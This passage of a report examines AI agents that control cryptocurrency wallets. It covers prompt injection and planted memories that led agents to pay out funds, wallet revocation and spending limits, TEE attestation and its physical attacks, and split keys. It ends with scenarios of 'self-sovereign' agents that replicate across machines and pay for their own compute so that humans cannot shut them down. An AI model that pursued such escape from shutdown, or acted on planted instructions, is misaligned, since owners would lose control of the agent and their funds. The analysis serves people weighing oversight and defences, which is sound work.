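The experiments partly support the argument that these are the failings of early models. In the tests by Patlan and colleagues, the more capable models resisted both prompt injection and planted memories better than the weaker ones. All four models are now several generations old, so the 55.1 per cent figure is not a sound estimate for the models of late 2026. Marino and Juels also accept that agent safety may be solvable. They call a 2026 benchmark by Dai and colleagues, which tests whether agents fall for blockchain fraud, a promising but incomplete start.

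A better model would probably have avoided Lobstar Wilde's mistake. The agent had a rough figure for what it had spent, and a simple comparison with the market price would have shown that $300 could not buy 52 million tokens.

Persuasion is harder to rule out because attackers can keep trying. Suppose a model gives in to one hostile message in 500, and each attempt is independent. Over 482 attempts, the number Freysa received, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (499/500)^482, or about 62 per cent. Real attempts are not independent, since a model may refuse the same argument every time, but attackers can also learn from earlier failures and use more capable models. An agent that holds money for years would need a far lower failure rate than one that holds it for a week.

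Better reasoning also helps less when the agent's information is false. An agent could check a remembered payment against the blockchain, but no public record shows what its user asked for last week, so a well-written false instruction in its memory may look the same as a real one. In the AIXBT case, a model that refused orders from the dashboard would have stopped the thief, but it might also have refused its operators. An agent therefore needs a way to recognize its principal that an attacker cannot copy.

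Developers can supply some of this protection outside the model. Patlan and colleagues recommend integrity checks on stored memory, so that only verified information influences a payment. A spending limit in the wallet could have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer no matter how confused the agent was. But whoever can change that limit has a power over the funds that the agent lacks.

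## What control do commercial agent wallets leave with the user?

Several companies now sell agent wallets with the kind of spending limit that Lobstar Wilde lacked. Most of these wallets let the user cut off the agent and withdraw any unspent funds. How reliably this works depends on where the private key is and whose signature the wallet accepts.

### Four ways to give an agent a wallet

| Design | Who can spend | Who can revoke the agent's access | Who can recover the balance |
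|---|---|---|---|
| Raw key in the agent's files | Anyone who can read the file | Nobody, except by moving the funds to a new address | Anyone with a copy of the key |
| Signing service run by a company | The agent, through the company | The user or the company | The user, if the company cooperates |
| Smart account with separate owner and agent keys | The agent and the owner | The owner | The owner |
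| Key split among several parties | Any group with enough shares | The parties whose shares the agent needs | Any group with enough shares |

A raw key is the simplest design and the hardest to revoke. The address depends on the key, so nobody can change the key and keep the same address. To cut off the agent, the user has to use her own copy of the key to send everything to a new address before the agent or a thief sends it elsewhere. According to a post on Binance's site about Coinbase's newer wallets, many agent projects still leave private keys on disk or embed them in the agent's code. AgentKit, the toolkit Coinbase released in November 2024, works with either a key the developer stores or Coinbase's signing service, so an agent built with it may follow either of the first two designs.

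Coinbase launched Agentic Wallets, a signing service for agents, on 11 February 2026. According to Coinbase's documentation, the agent logs in with a code sent by email and can then send or trade tokens, while the private key stays in the company's infrastructure. Coinbase also screens every transfer against US sanctions lists before it reaches the blockchain and blocks those that fail. The company's announcement, *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026), nevertheless calls the wallets "non-custodial" and promises "true self-custody". This may mean that Coinbase's staff cannot sign without the user's authority, because the keys are in trusted hardware. But the user does not have self-custody in the usual sense, because she needs Coinbase's servers to sign and so cannot recover her money without the company.

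Anyone who can read the user's inbox can obtain the email login code, and people often give agents access to their email. An agent with that access might be able to log itself back in after the user has ended its session.

Another of Coinbase's wallet tools gives the agent less freedom. The agent can pay only for services that use x402, a payment standard for software, and it cannot send money to an arbitrary address or change its own limits. This would stop a simple theft, but a thief could still set up a paid x402 service and get the agent to buy from it.

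Coinbase for Agents, launched in June 2026, instead connects an agent to the user's account at the exchange. At launch, users could give the agent a separate portfolio or let it use their main account, but they could not yet set exact limits. Coinbase compared the product to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, which was accurate only for users who chose a separate portfolio. Coinbase added the limits on 11 November, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). Users can now cap each trade and the total traded in 24 hours, and can halt trading after a chosen percentage loss. The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading* reports the company's claim that agents cannot bypass these limits, because they run on Coinbase's servers and only the logged-in user can change them. The user still bears the losses from any trade the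 agent makes.

Control can also vary on a single network. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) covered the May launch of Base MCP, which uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. With Base MCP, the agent can only propose a payment. According to Base's documentation, the agent sends the user a link, she reviews and approves the payment, and the agent then checks whether it went through. Base's *Approval Mode* adds that other modes may follow. The user can instead grant a spend permission, which authorizes an address in advance to take a fixed amount of one token from her smart account per period, until an end date. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026) reported in November that agents could now receive, transfer and spend funds on Base, but it did not identify who holds the key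 or approves the payments, so it is unclear how much control the user keeps.

With a split key, several parties each hold a share and nobody has the complete key. A set number of them can jointly compute an ordinary signature without assembling the key. Cobo sells an agent wallet based on this method. Suppose any two of three shares are enough to sign, and the user, the company and the agent's server hold one each. The agent pays with the company's help, which the company can withdraw. The user can recover the funds together with the company, or with the share on the agent's server if the company closes. But if the company and the agent's server hold the only two shares, the user depends on the company just as she would with an ordinary signing service.

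### Revoking an agent's key

TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a smart account on TON, a blockchain associated with the messaging app Telegram. The agent generates a private key and keeps it in a local file. The user then creates the wallet contract from her ordinary TON wallet, and the contract records her address as the owner and the agent's public key as the "operator". TON calls this a split-key design, although it uses two complete keys. The agent can spend everything in the contract but nothing in the user's ordinary wallet.

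Suppose the contract holds $500 in tokens and the user notices a payment she did not expect.

1. She selects "Revoke" on TON's website and confirms the transaction with her owner key. She does not need the agent's cooperation or access to its server.
2. Until the network processes her transaction, the agent's key still works. If the agent makes a $50 payment in the meantime, that payment stands.
3. The contract checks that the order came from the owner's address, and sets the operator key to zero.
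4. Another payment, which the agent had already signed, reaches the contract a moment later. It fails because the contract no longer stores a key that matches the signature.
5. The remaining $450 stays in the contract, where only the owner can move it. She can withdraw it or install a key for a different agent.

The delay before step 3 is the main danger. TON warns that an agent could spend the whole balance before the owner reacts, and advises users to deposit only what they can afford to lose. It also describes the contracts as an unaudited preview and recommends a test network for experiments. A programming error in the contract could let someone withdraw the money without either key, or prevent the owner from withdrawing it.

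The smart account checks the agent's authority when a payment arrives, so revoking that authority also blocks payments the agent has signed but not yet sent. A signing service checks before it signs, so freezing the agent does not recall transactions already signed and released, as Wang (2026) acknowledges in *AESP*, a proposed protocol for agent payments. The agent could keep a signed transaction and broadcast it after the freeze.

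Neither kind of revocation automatically cancels an allowance, which is a standing permission for another address to withdraw tokens. On Ethereum and similar networks, the token's contract records allowances, so an attacker who controls an agent for one minute could grant himself an allowance and use it after the owner has removed the agent's key. The owner has to cancel allowances separately or move the tokens out first.

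### How much a compromised agent can lose

A hypothetical wallet holds $1,000, with caps of $20 per payment and $100 per session. If an attacker takes over the agent, the wallet can lose at most $100 for each session that runs before the user acts, up to the full $1,000.

| Sessions before the user acts | Most the agent can lose | Payments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 5 |
| 3 | $300 | 15 |
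| 10 or more | $1,000 | 50 |

The per-payment cap forces an attacker to make more payments, which may give the user time to notice, but it does not change the maximum loss. The session cap is also weak if the attacker can open new sessions, which may be possible if the agent can read the login codes in the user's email.

A spend permission avoids this problem because it sets limits by time. An allowance of $100 a day for seven days exposes at most $700, even if the user never looks at the account. But an attacker can take $100 just before the daily reset and another $100 just after it, so the user could lose $200 within minutes.

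These maximums also hold only if the wallet counts payments correctly. Suppose an agent with a $100 session cap has already spent $80 and submits five payments of $20 at once. If the wallet checks all five before recording any of them, each appears to fit within the cap, and the total reaches $180. Wang's design prevents this by reserving the money in the same step as the check. But it does not convert between currencies, so a user who sets a $100 limit for each of three tokens has put $300 at risk.

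Trading limits are harder to translate into a maximum loss. Under Coinbase's auto-stop, an agent with a 5 per cent threshold stops placing trades once a $1,000 portfolio falls below $950. The portfolio can keep losing value after that, because the user still owns whatever the agent bought.

MetaMask, which makes a widely used wallet, offers under certain conditions to cover up to $10,000 in losses on agent transactions that it had deemed safe. The user might get her money back this way even though nobody can reverse the payment.

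### Requiring a human's approval

Wang's proposal, published in March 2026, goes further than most of these products to keep humans in charge. Its principle is that agents should be "economically capable but never economically sovereign". The software checks eight things before each payment: the amount, the time of day, the recipient, the blockchain, the type of transaction, whether it is the agent's first payment, the balance that would remain, and the daily, weekly and monthly budgets. If the payment passes every check, the software signs it at once. Otherwise, it sends an approval request to the owner's phone. Any increase in the budget also requires her fingerprint or face scan. She can freeze the agent at any time. The software derives each agent's key from her master secret, so she can regenerate the key and move the funds even if the agent's machine is gone.

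This control slows payments down. Wang aims to keep the automatic checks and signing below 200 milliseconds for a typical payment, but a request to the owner stays open for 30 minutes by default and then expires. An agent that finds a good price at night may lose it while the owner sleeps. For very small payments, the owner's time can be worth more than the purchase. If she spends ten seconds on each of 200 purchases that cost 10 cents, she works for over half an hour to approve $20 of spending. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* calls this an unsolved problem for payments between machines.

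Too many approval requests can also make the owner's approval meaningless. Wang gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes, until the owner stops reading them. The proposal does not yet limit the number of requests.

Wang also hopes to block at least 90 per cent of unauthorized payments automatically while stopping or delaying no more than 5 per cent of legitimate ones, but has not yet reported results. The design does not quite match the first target, because it sends payments that fail a check to the owner, and an unauthorized payment would go through if she approved it without reading it. The guarantee also holds only if the agent cannot reach the signing software without going through the checks. If the developer leaves another route open, a compromised agent can ignore the limits.

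### The payment standards x402 and AP2

x402 takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a web status code that engineers reserved in the 1990s and that websites hardly used. An agent requests something from a server, such as a set of data, and the server replies with a price. The agent's wallet signs an authorization to transfer that amount in USDC, a dollar stablecoin. A company called a facilitator submits the authorization to the blockchain and pays the fee, and the server delivers the data. The agent needs no account with the seller and no ether for fees. The standard does not determine how much an agent may spend, which depends on the wallet.

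AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol that Google announced in September 2025, has the user authorize purchases by signing a "mandate" that records what the agent may buy and on what terms. The seller or payment company can then compare the purchase with the mandate. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* groups AP2 with the standards built on card networks, several of which are adding support for stablecoins. A mandate can help settle a dispute about who should pay for a mistake, but it does not recover a stablecoin payment that the seller refuses to return.

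### How much do agents really pay?

The number of x402 transactions is poor evidence of demand, because facilitators pay the fees and one person can control both buyer and seller. Reppel and Nickerson cited more than 50 million of these transactions as proof that the standard was "battle-tested". Later, in May 2026, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, told investors that there would soon be "billions of agents transacting", according to PYMNTS.

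In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million on Base over the 280 days to 23 June 2026. They estimated that anyone could generate that many payments for about $356,000 in fees. To see who was paying whom, they traced where the paying wallets got their money and where the sellers sent the money they received. In 21.2 per cent of payments, the money went back to the same wallet or circulated in a closed loop. Another 63.8 per cent stayed within a group of linked wallets. The remaining 15 per cent reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify.

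The linked wallets do not prove fraud, since a company that manages wallets for many customers could produce the same pattern. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range for genuine use, from the $187,861 that demonstrably reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue to at most $20.3 million that was not provably manufactured. Demand also appears weak, since the catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, of whom 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

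Other counts differ widely. Visa's research, commissioned with the data company Artemis, reports $15.0 million across 109.6 million x402 transactions on several blockchains by April 2026, excluding those Artemis identified as artificial. The average is about 14 cents per transaction, although Visa describes it as a fraction of a cent. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that Artemis classed 64 per cent of transactions between November 2025 and February 2026 as "gamed", but Artemis keeps its full method secret so that cheats cannot adapt to it. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) used a smaller set of facilitators' addresses and found only 11.64 million payments on Base, worth $639,049.

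*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) points out that an x402 payment looks like any other authorized USDC transfer on the blockchain. The records also don't show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made the payment, so agents' payments are hard to identify. Monthly volume doesn't suggest a boom, since CryptoSlate reports that it fell from $5.15 million in November 2025 to $1.19 million in May 2026.

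### When the user cannot recover the money

Most of these products give an agent delegated access to money that the user can still withdraw. Gong considers this the right goal, and argues that agents are economically useful when people can safely delegate more to them, which does not require maximum autonomy. But some configurations leave the user without any power of recovery:

- The agent generates a raw key and the user never copies it. She can still read it from the disk while she controls the server, but not after someone wipes the machine.
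- A smart account lists the agent's address as its owner, or the user loses her owner key. The contract then treats her like any stranger and rejects her withdrawal.
- The login for a signing service belongs to an email account that she cannot open, or the company shuts down and she has no way to export the key.
- Other parties have enough shares of a split key to spend the money, while she has too few to sign without them and they refuse to help.

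In the last two cases, a company or another person usually has the control that the user lacks. In the first two, the agent comes closer to having that control, though whoever runs its machine can usually still read its key.

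## Can a key be kept where no human can reach it?

Some developers keep an agent's key in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed area of a processor, to try to stop even the person who runs the machine from reading it. A program inside a TEE can generate a key that its developer never sees. But people still write the program, supply the machine and often decide which version runs. In 2025, researchers also showed that someone with physical access to the machine can break the TEE's protection.

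### How a TEE and its attestation work

A trusted execution environment (TEE) keeps out the machine's administrator by encrypting the program's memory and isolating the program from the operating system. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the developer's claim about what is running.

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a number of fixed length computed from a file, and changing a single character in the file gives a different hash. This number is called the measurement.
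2. The program generates a private key inside the TEE and computes the matching address.
3. The program requests an attestation and supplies a short piece of data to go into it, such as the address.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the data together. A chain of certificates links this signature to the manufacturer.
5. An outsider checks the signature, computes the hash of the published program and compares it with the measurement.

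If the two hashes match and the hardware is sound, the outsider knows that the published program supplied that address. She can then read the code to check whether it generates the key as its developer claims and whether it ever releases the key.

Software usually loads in several stages, and the hardware combines their hashes into one number. Phala, a company that runs a network of TEE machines, explains the calculation. A register in the processor starts at zero, and each new component changes its value:

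new value = hash(old value, hash of the component)

The final value depends on every component and their order, so nobody can remove a component from the record afterwards. An outsider with the list of components can repeat the calculation and check whether the result matches.

The comparison is harder in practice because the outsider has to turn the published source code into exactly the file that the machine loaded. According to Phala's guide to checking TEE_HEE, the agent that Nous Research helped build, this was not yet fully possible for the operating system underneath the agent. Outsiders could download the finished system and search it for back doors, but that takes far more skill than reading source code. The developers also could not publish one settings file, because it contained passwords for outside services. The guide instead describes a zero-knowledge proof, and includes code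 for it, which shows that the file names the right program without revealing the other settings.

### TEE_HEE

TEE_HEE began posting on X on 29 October 2024. Its developers came from Nous Research, an AI company, and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research company Flashbots. They wanted to fix what they saw as a flaw in agents such as Truth Terminal. Nous Research argues that nobody could verify Truth Terminal's independence, because a developer with an agent's password can post from its account, or delete its posts, without anyone noticing. A promise not to use the password would not solve this, because a person who has seen a password cannot prove that they have forgotten it.

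The agent held an X account, the email account linked to it, and the private key to an Ethereum address. The wallet was easier to secure than the X account because the program generated the key inside the TEE and did not send it to any outside service. The X account had first belonged to a human, so the program had to replace the passwords with ones it generated and close the other ways to log in. It then produced an attestation containing the account's name.

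An attestation with only the name of an X account does not show which Ethereum address belongs to the agent. According to Phala, the attestation also included a key the agent could use to sign transactions and messages. If that was the wallet's key, the attestation would show the agent's address.

The language model ran outside the TEE, and the program reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many suppliers. Nous Research acknowledges that it trusted OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Anyone who could alter the model's replies could have changed what the agent posted. If the program also let the model choose payments, the same person could have redirected the agent's ether without learning the key.

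The makers could also unplug the single machine that ran the agent, and the program would reveal the "account credentials" to its administrator after seven days. A copy of the project's documentation, Ecosyste.ms' *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* (2024), lists a technically irreversible transfer of control as a requirement for true autonomy and the seven-day release as a security feature. The two are hard to reconcile. The release was a sensible precaution for an experiment, but it meant the agent's exclusive control of its X account was due to end after a week.

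The release may not have included the key to the ether wallet. Nous Research describes the release as a way to recover the account or pass it to a new AI owner, and does not mention the key. If the program released only the passwords, the developers could take back the X account but not the ether.

It is unclear what happened to the agent's ether, or whether it ever had much. Nous Research states that TEE_HEE could send and receive ether, but the only routine it describes is posting every 30 minutes. Anyone who knows the agent's address can look up its balance on the blockchain, but an untouched balance would not show whether the key no longer exists or its holder is just not using it.

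According to Phala's timeline, someone created a memecoin called $TEE 34 minutes after the developers announced the agent, and its paper value reached $45 million. The developers published their code about two and a half hours after the token appeared, so the first buyers could not have checked it. Phala claims that the attestation proves the agent had no link to the token. At most, it could show that the program had no function for creating or managing the token, not what the developers did on other computers. The developers stated that the experiment was not affiliated with any token.

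Oasis' *The Agentic Web* calls TEE_HEE the first "provably autonomous" agent. An outsider could check much about the program, but the attestation did not cover the model that wrote the agent's posts.

### Who can replace the program?

Developers normally want to update a program after launch. A new version needs access to the same key to keep using the same address. Whoever approves new versions can therefore approve one that sends them the assets, even if they never see the private key.

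*Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) quotes a developer who offers three ways to govern updates to an agent in a TEE. One person can approve them with a single key, several people can approve them through a multisig, which requires a set number of signatures, or the members of a decentralized organization can vote on them. With a single key, one person can replace the program that controls the funds. The other two methods require more people to agree, but those people may be colleagues, or a few of them may hold most of the votes.

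The same developer worked on Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents built with ElizaOS run on Phala's TEE machines. Each agent begins by issuing its own token, and successful agents can create new agents. Hu and colleagues do not report which arrangement governs updates to these agents. The developer described a kill switch that stops the server from running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. This removes unpopular agents, but an agent that did harm would keep running while its token rose in price.

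The TEE did not protect Spore.fun's agents from planted memories. Adversaries filled one agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed it owned the token.

Oasis, which runs a blockchain called Sapphire, sells a different system. Its paper *Decentralized Key Management* names seven popular trading agents and says it is often unclear how they generate and store keys. Oasis' own system keeps keys in encrypted storage on Sapphire and runs the agent in a TEE. Oasis claims that no developer or node operator can read the keys, but this is a vendor's description of its own product. Oasis also says that the rules for upgrades are publicly visible on the blockchain. It gives a trading agent called WT3 as an example, but does not specify who can approve a new version of it. A public record of upgrades helps users only if they have time to withdraw their money before a bad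 version runs.

The company Autonomys describes another agent, the Funding Agent, that pays for its own hosting. Autonomys says the agent runs in a TEE on Secret Network and its wallet's keys never leave the TEE. Users contribute USDC, which the agent spends on more computing credit when its credit runs low. If this account is accurate, the agent could keep running after its developer stopped paying, as long as it had money and Secret Network accepted it as a customer. TEE_HEE's makers did not describe a way for that agent to pay for its own hosting.

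### What builders want from a sealed key

Hu and colleagues studied why people build such agents. They interviewed 13 people for 60 to 90 minutes each and analysed ten recorded talks, eight of them from a conference in 2025. They recruited the interviewees, mostly developers or founders, by contacting known developers and through referrals. The study is therefore good evidence of what some builders believe, but it cannot show how common those beliefs are or whether the keys are secure.

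The interviewees disagreed on what makes an agent decentralized. Several meant a program that nobody can alter after launch. A manager at a finance company objected that the models and the logic connecting them usually run on ordinary, centralized systems.

Their main motive was trust. One interviewee said the arrangement appealed to investors because "private keys are held by agents, not humans, so it won't be dumped". Dumping a token means selling a large holding at once, which drives down the price for everyone else. Sealing the key can protect investors from a founder who wants to do this, even if the agent is bad at managing money. But the agent can still sell unless its code forbids it.

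According to Hu and colleagues, developers who cannot intervene cannot correct an agent that makes a mistake or falls for a trick, but if they keep a kill switch, investors have to trust them again. Some interviewees proposed a compromise in which a group of people could jointly veto risky actions, freeze the agent or approve its upgrades. Humans would still control the agent, but no single person could abuse that control.

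The paper goes too far in claiming that developers cannot shut down agents of this kind after launch. One of its own interviewees said that most current agents collapse when someone cuts off their data or their access to outside services. Another said that his team controlled whether its agent stayed running. Allen and colleagues use the term "execution autonomy" for a program's independence from the people who run its machines, as distinct from the model's ability to make decisions. A TEE provides only part of this independence, because the host is not supposed to be able to change the program but can still turn it off.

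The paper's account of particular agents also needs checking. It describes Truth Terminal as independently managing its own wallet, but Ayrey said he managed it.

### Whom an outsider still has to trust

With a sealed key, an outsider has to rely on several other parties instead of a developer's promise to leave the money alone.

| Party | What it could do | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
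| Manufacturer | Sign a false attestation, or sell a processor with a flaw | That the signature is the manufacturer's |
| Author of the code | Write in a way to release the key or take orders | The published code, if it produces the same hash |
| Whoever approves upgrades | Install a version that pays the money to someone else | The new measurement and the new code, if they are public |
| Host | Turn off the machine, block its messages or attack the hardware | Sometimes, which company runs the machine |
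| Model supplier | Change or refuse the replies that lead to payments | Very little, if the model runs outside a TEE |

One person or company may have several of these roles. TEE_HEE's makers wrote its code and could also unplug its machine. This overlap matters because a TEE protects least well against someone with physical access to the machine.

### The physical attacks of 2025

In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three attacks on TEEs. One, Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, let an attacker read and change memory protected by SGX, an older Intel TEE. Another, WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, let an attacker recover protected information. Intel acknowledges that either method could expose the keys that SGX machines use to sign attestations.

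Both attacks worked only on machines with an older type of memory, but TEE.fail, which followed in late October, worked on the current type. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), it defeats the latest TEEs from all three chipmakers, including TDX, the Intel technology that TEE_HEE used. The attack takes about three minutes and uses cheap equipment, but it requires physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

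An attacker who reads a TEE's memory may find the agent's private key and spend its funds. A stolen attestation key is a wider problem because whoever has it can sign a false measurement. A developer could then keep an agent's private key in an ordinary file and still present what looks like proof that no human can read it. Outsiders who checked the signature and the hash would find nothing wrong.

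Intel and AMD did not promise a fix. SecurityWeek reports that both companies consider attacks that require physical access to be outside what their products protect against, and that no software or firmware update can fix the weakness behind Battering RAM. Intel did not plan to list the first two attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It pointed out that some newer processors have a feature that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but TEE.fail affects those generations too. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the newer attack did not change the company's position.

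This position is reasonable for a bank that rents machines in a guarded building and mainly fears intruders on the network. It is much less useful to developers who claim that no human can reach an agent's key, because somebody always has access to the machine. KU Leuven (2025) gives data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might gain access, and adds that the attack leaves no trace. Phala's assurance in 2024 that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with TEE_HEE no longer holds. There is no sign that anyone extracted TEE_HEE's key this way, but an outsider could not rule it out.

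Developers have responded by trying to verify where a machine is. *TEE.salon @ Buenos Aires 6th Edition (11/18/2025)* (2025), the programme of a developers' meeting, includes a session on "Proof of Cloud", which uses registries of verified hardware to protect against physical attacks. Intel similarly suggests that owners can demonstrate which machines they control. An outsider could then reject an attestation from a machine in somebody's garage, but would still have to trust the company that runs the data centre and its staff.

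### Splitting the key

A threshold key, the kind of split key that some commercial agent wallets use, does not depend on a single machine. Suppose nine holders have one share each and a signature needs five. Any five holders can sign a payment, and any five can block one by refusing, because only four shares remain. In general, if a signature needs t of n shares, any t holders can sign and any n − t + 1 can block.

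| Shares needed, out of 9 | Smallest group that can sign | Smallest group that can block | Shares that can be lost safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 |

A higher threshold makes the money harder to steal but easier to lose by accident. With a threshold of nine, one failed hard disk could leave the funds stuck forever.

When nine holders share a key with a threshold of five, any of 126 different groups of five can spend the money, even though the developer can truthfully say that no one holds the key. The arrangement also gives little protection if all nine holders are computers that one company rents.

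Independence between the holders matters more than their number. If each of the nine has an independent 10 per cent chance of being hacked, an attacker has about a 0.09 per cent chance of getting five or more shares, compared with 10 per cent for a single machine with the complete key. If all nine use the same processor and one remote flaw opens them all, the risk rises back towards 10 per cent.

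*Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, applies this method to agents. Several computers each run a copy of the agent and hold a share of the key, and they sign a payment only after they agree on it. This costs more than running one copy. Getting the copies to agree may also be difficult, since copies of a language model can respond differently to the same prompt.

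In the post's design, the user starts with the complete key and splits it herself, so she could keep a copy. That is fine for the post's purpose, which is to protect her money if somebody hacks a server. To keep the money from the user as well, the holders would have to create their shares jointly, so that the complete key never existed.

Nous Research argues that only secure hardware can give an agent exclusive ownership, and that cryptography that splits a secret among several parties cannot. This is partly right, because people who hold shares can conspire, whereas a sound TEE gives nobody a share to misuse. But the attacks of 2025 showed that a single TEE does not reliably exclude its host. Developers can combine the two methods by putting each share in a TEE run by a different company. If signing requires five shares, an attacker would have to break into five machines or persuade five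 companies to help. Oasis' system has many nodes, but Oasis says a TEE decrypts the key before signing with it, so the complete key is in one place at that moment.

One reply to the forum post proposes replacing the private key with a smart contract, so that there would be no secret to steal. The contract would hold the funds and pay out when it received a mathematical proof that an agreed program had chosen the payment. According to the post, such proofs still take too much computation for large language models, though they may suit simpler programs. The contract would also need a rule about which program it accepts, and anyone who could change that rule could take the money.

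## What happens to the assets when the agent is switched off?

When an agent is switched off, what happens to its cryptocurrency depends on who still has a usable key. A human may withdraw the funds, someone may restart the agent from a backup, or nobody may ever be able to move the funds again. An agent would therefore have to keep running to keep control of its money. That takes steady funding and somebody willing to sell it computing power. Agents can already buy some of what they need if a human gives them money, but they have more trouble earning money and setting themselves up on new machines.

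### Two kinds of autonomy

Allen and colleagues attribute part of the confusion about such agents to the word "autonomous", which means different things in AI and in blockchain development. In AI, it describes a system that acts on what it perceives and learns instead of following fixed rules. They call this intelligence autonomy. Blockchain developers use it for smart contracts, which follow fixed rules but have execution autonomy, meaning that outsiders cannot easily alter, censor or shut them down.

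An agent that plans its own trades may have a lot of intelligence autonomy, but it has no execution autonomy if an administrator can turn off its server. A wallet adds neither kind, because it only automates payments, and Allen and colleagues point out that ordinary financial systems can do that too. They accept that a blockchain makes it harder to block an agent's payments or treat them differently from a person's, but the agent still stops when its server does.

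*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design paper about agents that outlive their owners, argues that such an agent gets its resistance to human control from the infrastructure it runs on. This is true of a smart contract, because thousands of computers run it and it keeps running if one of them is turned off. But a large language model takes too much computation to run that way. It runs on ordinary machines outside the blockchain, so an agent can be much easier to switch off than a smart contract that holds its money.

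### Recovery, restart or loss

Suppose an agent has $50,000 in ether under a single private key, and its host turns off the server for good.

| What survives | What can happen to the $50,000 |
|---|---|
| The developer's copy of the key | The developer can move the money, with or without the agent |
| A backup of the program, its memory and the key | Whoever has the backup can restart the agent, which can then spend again |
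| A backup of the program and its memory, without the key | The agent can restart but cannot spend the money |
| No copy of the key | Nobody can move the money |

Anyone who restores an agent from a full backup can usually read the key in it and take the money themselves. If the host later turned the old server back on, two copies of the agent would have the same key, and neither could stop the other from spending. An agent restored from an old backup may also not remember what it has already paid. Lobstar Wilde gave away its tokens after a restart that left out a much smaller piece of information.

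In the last row, the money becomes a stranded asset. TEE_HEE's makers could have caused this by unplugging its single machine, if the wallet's key existed nowhere else. The host gains nothing by doing this, because it still can't collect the money. Strangers can keep sending tokens to the address, and nobody will be able to move those either. However, a thief who had already obtained an allowance could still withdraw tokens that the owner cannot.

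Stranding also affects the decision to switch an agent off. A developer who would lose $50,000 by stopping a misbehaving agent has a reason to wait and hope that it improves. With a spare key to the wallet, the developer could stop it at once and still recover the money. Being able to reclaim the money is separate from being able to stop the agent, but it makes stopping the agent easier.

### Four levels of independence

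An agent that nobody could switch off would avoid these outcomes. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how one might come about and divides the path into four levels. It defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that obtains the resources it needs and keeps operating without ongoing human involvement.

| Level | What the agent can do | How humans can stop it |
|---|---|---|
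| 1 | Use tools, with accounts and computing that a human supplies | End the program or cancel its accounts |
| 2 | Control funds and earn at least as much as it costs to run | Shut down the machine it runs on |
| 3 | Start copies of itself on other machines | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Also revise its strategies, tools and code as conditions change | No single organization can do it alone |

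Level 2 has a financial condition:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the revenue the agent can expect over some period, and C is what it costs to run over the same period, including the model, other tools, servers, transaction fees and money wasted on failed attempts. But meeting this condition doesn't make an agent harder to switch off. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that shutting down its machine can disable it regardless of its balance.

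Level 3 is meant to remove this weakness by requiring that new copies appear faster than hosts and authorities take old ones down. The agent would then be a series of copies, any of which could disappear without ending the rest.

Qu and colleagues describe three arrangements for controlling the copies' money. Each copy could have its own wallet and keep what it earns. All the copies could share one wallet that the developer set up and can empty. Or each copy could have a private wallet and pay part of its surplus, as a kind of tax, into another wallet that it shares with the developer. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers have more reason to build them. If so, a human could reclaim at least some of the money from early agents of this kind.

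If an agent runs as several copies, giving each its own wallet would make them more independent, but shutting one down could leave its funds inaccessible. With a shared wallet, the remaining copies could still use the funds, but a thief who broke into any copy with the shared key could spend everything.

Qu and colleagues say that fully self-sovereign agents do not exist yet but may be possible in the near term. Their examples of partly self-sovereign agents include Truth Terminal, which did not control its own wallet.

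### How long a gift could last

An agent with savings can run for years without meeting the condition for Level 2. Qu and colleagues cite MiniMax M2.5, which its developer says costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or $24 a day. An agent that spent $25 a day and earned nothing could run for 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, on $50,000, the amount that Andreessen gave Truth Terminal and Pash gave Lobstar Wilde.

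| Loss per day | How long $50,000 lasts |
|---|---|
| $10 | 5,000 days |
| $25 | 2,000 days |
| $100 | 500 days |
| $500 | 100 days |

A large enough endowment could last indefinitely. At a return of 5 per cent a year, $182,500 would produce $25 a day without shrinking, although the agent would need a safe place to invest it. These estimates also depend on the savings keeping their value. If the agent held its $50,000 in ether and the price halved on the first day, the money would last 1,000 days instead of 2,000.

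This means an agent may be able to rely on generosity instead of skill, as long as someone will sell it what it needs. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* concludes that an agent can already buy its own inference, the computation that produces a model's replies. It gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells the use of openly available models for cryptocurrency and does not require an account. Qu and colleagues add that OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency and that some cloud services are beginning to.

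An agent that can buy inference still depends on others to keep running. Its control program, memory and key also need a machine, which its host can turn off. The seller of the model can close, raise its prices or withdraw the model.

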